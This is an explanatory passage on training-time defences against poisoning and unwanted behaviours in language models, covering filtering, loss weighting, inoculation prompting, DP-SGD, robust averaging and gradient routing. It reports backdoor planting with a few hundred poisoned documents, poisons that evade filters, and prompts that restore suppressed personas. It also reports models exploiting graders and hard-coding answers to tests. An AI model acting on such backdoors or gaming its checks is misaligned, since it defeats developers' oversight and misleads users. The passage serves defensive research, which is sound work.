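Filters also make mistakes. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when the biology classifier catches 98 per cent of the hazardous documents, only 44 per cent of the documents it flags are hazardous. The other 56 per cent are harmless documents that are removed from the training data.

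Missed documents matter more when the unwanted text is deliberate poison, because a few hundred can be enough to plant a backdoor. A filter that caught 90 per cent of 2,500 poisoned documents would leave 250, and that number reliably planted the gibberish backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Poison may also have no obvious features for a filter to detect. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that filters that caught every example in a standard backdoor dataset detected less than 6 per cent of a subtler poison, and that none of 11 defences applied to the data consistently stopped it. They recommend that developers also audit the trained model and inspect its internal workings.

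### Weighting and diluting examples

A developer who has doubts about a source can keep its examples but give them less weight in the loss:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \rho_i\,\ell_i(\theta)$$

A factor ρ of 1 leaves an example unchanged, and a factor of 0 removes it. With a factor of 0.1, the first gradient of example B, the harmful request with the rare word, shrinks from (−0.5, −0.5) to (−0.05, −0.05). Plain SGD then moves the weights a tenth as far.

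Adam can cancel this protection because its step sizes depend little on the scale of the slopes. If only the doubtful source uses the rare word, w₂ moves about as far as it would without the lower factor. Lower factors still help for weights that other examples also use. For a trigger that appears in only one source, a small factor may have little effect, but a factor of zero prevents the model from learning the trigger from that source.

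The developer also needs a way to choose the factors. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) covers methods that select reliable examples during training. A simple rule is to skip the examples with the highest loss, but that would also discard correct examples that are rare.

Adding good examples is another way to reduce the share of bad ones in the average loss. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the resulting models the usual questions about unrelated topics, with and without an instruction to format the answer as a string of Python code.

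| Insecure code in the mixture | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompt | Misaligned answers, code format |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |

The helpful conversations almost eliminated misalignment on prompts that resembled them, but reduced it much less on prompts that resembled the coding tasks, just as clean examples without the rare word leave w₂ unchanged in the two-weight model. Training on the good examples afterwards worked better. After 10,000 of them, GPT-4o still gave misaligned answers to 0.41 per cent of questions in the code format, about ten times the rate without that format.

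### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

In inoculation prompting, the developer keeps the bad answer in the training data but adds an instruction to give that answer. The developer leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

Adding a third input to the two-weight model shows why this could work. Let x₃ be 1 if the prompt tells the model to comply with everything, and suppose the model already tends to obey, with w₁ = −3 and w₃ = 5. It complies with an ordinary harmful request 4.7 per cent of the time, and 88 per cent of the time when the prompt includes the instruction. A developer now has to train on harmful requests labelled "comply":

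- Without the instruction, the loss slope is −0.95, and all of the learning goes into w₁. If training continues until the model complies 99 per cent of the time, it will comply with ordinary harmful requests at that rate too.
- With the instruction, the slope is only −0.12, and w₁ and w₃ share the learning equally. When compliance with the instruction present reaches 99 per cent, w₁ has risen only to −1.7, and the model complies with ordinary harmful requests 15 per cent of the time.

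The instruction makes the bad answer less surprising to the model, so the updates are smaller, and part of each update changes weights that affect the output only when the instruction is present. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) similarly proposes that the instruction reduces the pressure on the model to change its behaviour everywhere.

The first test used maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. After training with "You always speak in Spanish" added to the prompt, GPT-4.1 answered new questions in English, often in capitals. The next tests used three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, including the insecure code. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced the broad misalignment, but the models still learned the narrow task.

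Tan and colleagues also tested a backdoor by fine-tuning a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code with a trigger and 6,000 of secure code without one. An instruction saying that the model was evil only when the prompt contained "an unusual token" made the trigger far less effective, even though the instruction did not name the trigger. Calling the model evil without mentioning a trigger weakened it much less. A developer can therefore use such an instruction without finding the poisoned examples, but needs a fairly accurate idea of what they teach.

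In *Inoculation Prompting*, a second group, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on Python solutions that passed the test in the prompt but failed on other inputs. They tried adding four different instructions to the training prompts, each asking for such solutions. With two of the four, the model became better at solving problems correctly than it had been before training. The bad solutions could still teach the model about Python and about following a request.

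If inoculation works by making the bad answer less surprising, instructions that already produce the behaviour before training should work best. In four tests, Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between how strongly an instruction produced the behaviour before training and how well it worked as an inoculation. In a fifth test, none of the instructions produced the behaviour beforehand, so the rule could not help to choose between them. The wording also mattered in ways that are hard to predict. An instruction to behave as if the user's solution were right became much less effective when the team replaced the word "Behave" with "Respond". Adding instructions to clean data did not significantly reduce performance on the main tasks, though it made one model worse at following other instructions.

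Both groups used supervised fine-tuning, but later work found that inoculation also helps in reinforcement learning. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models learned to exploit their graders while an instruction described this as acceptable. Their misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that never learned to cheat. Teaching the same idea through invented documents did not prevent the wider misalignment, although the model then said that exploiting graders was acceptable. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic used inoculation in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

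### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

The three-weight model also shows the main weakness of inoculation. Suppose a new prompt partly resembles the training instruction, so that x₃ is 0.5. Under this prompt, the model complies with a harmful request 38 per cent of the time before training and 81 per cent of the time after inoculated training.

Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. They re-examined the data in which users request insecure code for a security class, which had not seemed to cause broad misalignment. GPT-4.1 trained on this data was almost never misaligned on ordinary prompts, but 7.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the questions mentioned preparing materials for a class. The figure for GPT-4o was only 0.3 per cent.

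A stronger example is a dataset that trains GPT-4.1 to adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler when a prompt uses a certain format. Without inoculation, the model identified itself as Hitler in 31 per cent of answers. The team then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of them, the persona almost disappeared without the instruction but appeared nearly 100 per cent of the time with it. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back in many cases, despite meaning the opposite. When the models were trained with a different inoculation instruction, only prompts very similar to that instruction restored the persona, so the outcome depends heavily on the wording.

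*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the model's internal activations under different prompts. Prompts brought back more of the behaviour when their activations were closer to those under the training instruction. This similarity predicted the effect better than textual similarity alone. A developer who checks only for the exact instruction would therefore miss many prompts that bring the behaviour back.

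Training a model on its own answers instead of another model's reduces misalignment in some cases. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers, with an instruction asking for them. When another model had written the answers, 21.6 per cent of GPT-4.1's replies to unrelated questions were misaligned under the original instruction. When GPT-4.1 had written them, the figure was 11.6 per cent, and harmless or opposite versions of the instruction had no effect. Using the model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially but did not help Qwen3-32B.

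Africa and Holmes tried to stop users from being able to type the inoculation instruction. They added a new token to the model's vocabulary and trained only that token's weights until it represented the unwanted behaviour. They then used the token as the inoculation prompt and deleted it before deployment. When a Qwen model trained on reckless sports advice was given an English inoculation instruction, 32 per cent of its answers were misaligned after ordinary inoculation with added clean examples, compared with 0.1 per cent after inoculation with the token.

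The behaviour remained in the weights. A search that used the weights of a Gemma model found unusual prompts that restored the behaviour to nearly the level seen after ordinary inoculation. The search restored about half as much in an OLMo model and did not work on Qwen. A special token can also fail if the developer surrounds it with ordinary words during training. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) placed a quarantine token inside various English instructions, and every tested prompt that resembled those instructions raised misalignment.

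### Clipping each gradient and adding noise

Filters and prompts require some idea of which examples or behaviours are unwanted. Differentially private SGD, or DP-SGD, instead limits the influence of every example. Martín Abadi and colleagues introduced it for deep learning in 2016 to protect the people whose records are in the training data. Each step works as follows:

1. The program draws a random batch and computes a separate gradient g_i for each example.
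2. It clips each gradient separately, so that none is longer than a limit C.
3. It adds up the gradients and adds random noise to every entry of the sum. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation νC, where the developer chooses ν.
4. It divides by the batch size and passes the result to the optimiser.

Example B's first gradient, (−0.5, −0.5), has length 0.71. A limit of 0.1 shrinks it to (−0.071, −0.071). One step on B at a learning rate of 1, before any noise is added, raises the probability of complying from 0.5 to 0.535, compared with 0.731 without the limit. Example A's gradient also shrinks, from (0.5, 0) to (0.1, 0), because the limit does not depend on whether an example is malicious.

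With ν = 1, the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of 0.1, larger than B's contribution of 0.071. A thousand examples like B in one batch would contribute 71, well above the noise. The model can therefore still learn patterns that many examples share, but the noise hides the effect of a pattern found in only one.

The formal guarantee compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one example. For any set S of possible trained models, it requires

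$$P(\text{model from } D \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(\text{model from } D' \in S) + \delta$$

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a very small allowance for exceptions. Each training step weakens the protection, so a longer run needs more noise to keep the same ε.

Suppose ε is 2 and training on clean data has a 0.1 per cent chance of producing a model with a certain backdoor. Ignoring δ, one poisoned example can multiply that chance by at most e², or about 7.4, which raises it to 0.74 per cent. For k examples, the factor becomes e^(kε), and δ grows as well. The limit rises to 5.5 per cent with two poisoned examples and 40 per cent with three. With four, it exceeds 100 per cent, so the guarantee no longer limits the attack, though the attack might still fail. To limit the effect of 250 poisoned examples as tightly as an ε of 2 limits the effect of one, the developer would need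 an ε of 0.008.

Noise also makes the model less accurate. Each weight gets its own noise, so the total grows with the size of the model. For a billion weights, a limit of 0.1 and ν = 1, the noise typically has a length of about 3,200. Matching that length would take more than 31,000 gradients at the limit, all pointing the same way. Very large batches reduce the problem but require more computing. The noise most reduces what the model learns from rare, useful examples, because the method hides the kind of one-off information that Feldman considers necessary for accuracy.

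*VaultGemma* (2025) describes what was then the largest open-weight language model trained from the start with a differential privacy guarantee. Google's researchers detected no memorised training text in it, but it was less capable than models trained without the guarantee. This result supports DP-SGD as protection against memorisation, but does not show that the method would stop a few hundred coordinated examples from influencing the model.

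### Averaging across contributors

Sometimes a developer knows which contributor supplied each example. For instance, several hospitals might train a shared model, each sending a gradient computed from its own records. The developer can then combine the gradients in a way that limits any one hospital's influence.

Suppose four honest contributors report slopes of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 for a weight, and a malicious one reports −50. The mean is −9.2, which would move the weight far in the wrong direction. The median, or middle value, is 1.0. Another robust rule discards the highest and lowest values before averaging the rest.

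These rules work well if honest contributors roughly agree. Suppose instead that the honest slopes are −4, −1, 1 and 4, which average zero. An attacker can move the median to 1 by adding any value of at least 1. If the honest slopes were −0.4, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, the attacker could move it only to 0.1. The more the honest contributors' data vary, the more an attacker can achieve without sending an extreme value.

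Robust averaging can also discard legitimate information that only one contributor has. In the two-weight model, suppose the security company is the only one of five contributors whose data contain the authorisation code. The slopes for w₂ are then 0, 0, 0, 0 and −0.5. Their median is 0, so the model never learns the code. Taking the median would also have blocked a backdoor if an attacker had supplied the only examples containing the code.

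The protection depends on most contributors being honest. On the web, one person can publish under many names, so the number of sources doesn't reliably show how many people contributed.

### Choosing which weights an example may change

*Gradient Routing* (2024) proposed using labels to choose which weights each training example can change. During backpropagation, a mask blocks the example's gradients to the other weights. After training, the developer can set the chosen weights to zero to remove what training stored in them.

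Shilov and colleagues' version, called selective gradient masking, handles three kinds of text differently:

| Label | Weights used for the prediction | Weights the update can change |
|---|---|---|
| Topic to remove | All | Only the removable ones |
| Other topics | All except the removable ones | All except the removable ones |
| Uncertain | All | All |

Routing's main advantage over filtering is its handling of the uncertain category. Suppose a removable weight d also contributes to the model's score for harmful requests, and both d and w₁ start at zero. If the developer filters out the labelled examples, the first harmful example that the filter misses has a slope of −0.5. With routing, training on the labelled examples can first raise d until the model complies 99 per cent of the time. A missed example then has a slope of only −0.01, so it moves w₁ a fiftieth as far. Removing d afterwards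 leaves little of the behaviour.

Shilov and colleagues found a related effect in a model with 64 million weights, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. Unlabelled Spanish text mainly changed the weights reserved for Spanish. When they left some of the Spanish text unlabelled, their method removed Spanish more thoroughly than filtering did, though the model also became somewhat worse at English.

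They then used an imperfect classifier to label biology articles in Wikipedia and trained a model with 254 million weights. Masking removed more biology knowledge than filtering at any given level of general performance, but it made training on other subjects 6 per cent less efficient. They also measured how much biology text the model needed to catch up with an ordinary model.

| Method | Tokens needed to relearn biology |
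|---|---|
| RMU, an unlearning method applied after training | 13 million |
| Filtering biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering biology and neighbouring subjects | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave each restricted subject its own removable module. In a model with 800 million weights, the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. One training run can then supply versions with different abilities, for example one with the virology module for approved researchers and one without it for everyone else. As with an authorisation code, only approved users get the restricted ability, but the company that runs the model controls access directly instead of relying on a word in the prompt.

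Across models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, removing a module had nearly the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data. When only some of the data had labels, removing modules eliminated the subjects far more completely than filtering did. Roland and colleagues tested resistance to relearning with only about half a million tokens per subject, and expect a determined attacker with more data to recover some of the knowledge. Routing needs labelled examples of the unwanted material, so it offers no obvious protection against a backdoor that nobody suspects.

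*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning. Its method, GRAFT, directs updates from attempts flagged as cheating into extra weights, which are deleted before deployment. In small tests that included some tasks where cheating was impossible, the final models did not cheat, even when only one attempt in 17 was on these safe tasks. Penalising cheating failed to eliminate it in five of the test environments, even when half the attempts were on safe tasks. The safe tasks may account for some of GRAFT's improvement on the intended work.

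Africa and Holmes compared GRAFT with inoculation in supervised fine-tuning. The table shows how often a 32-billion-weight OLMo model misbehaved when a user typed the English inoculation instruction or a similar one. The last row gives an average harassment score out of 100.

| Behaviour | No defence | English instruction | Deleted token | GRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coding answers to programming tests | 93.6% | 80.9% | 10.4% | 5.0% |
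| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 22.5% | 32.9% | 26.7% | 19.7% |
| Harassment in replies | 81.8 | 26.4 | 40.6 | 4.8 |

GRAFT has an advantage in this test because its training never links the behaviour to the instruction. But with GRAFT, the OLMo model wrote correct code 49.9 per cent of the time, compared with 55.6 per cent with the deleted token and 60.3 per cent with the English instruction. In some GRAFT runs on the same programming task, the Qwen model wrote correct code only 0.1 per cent of the time.
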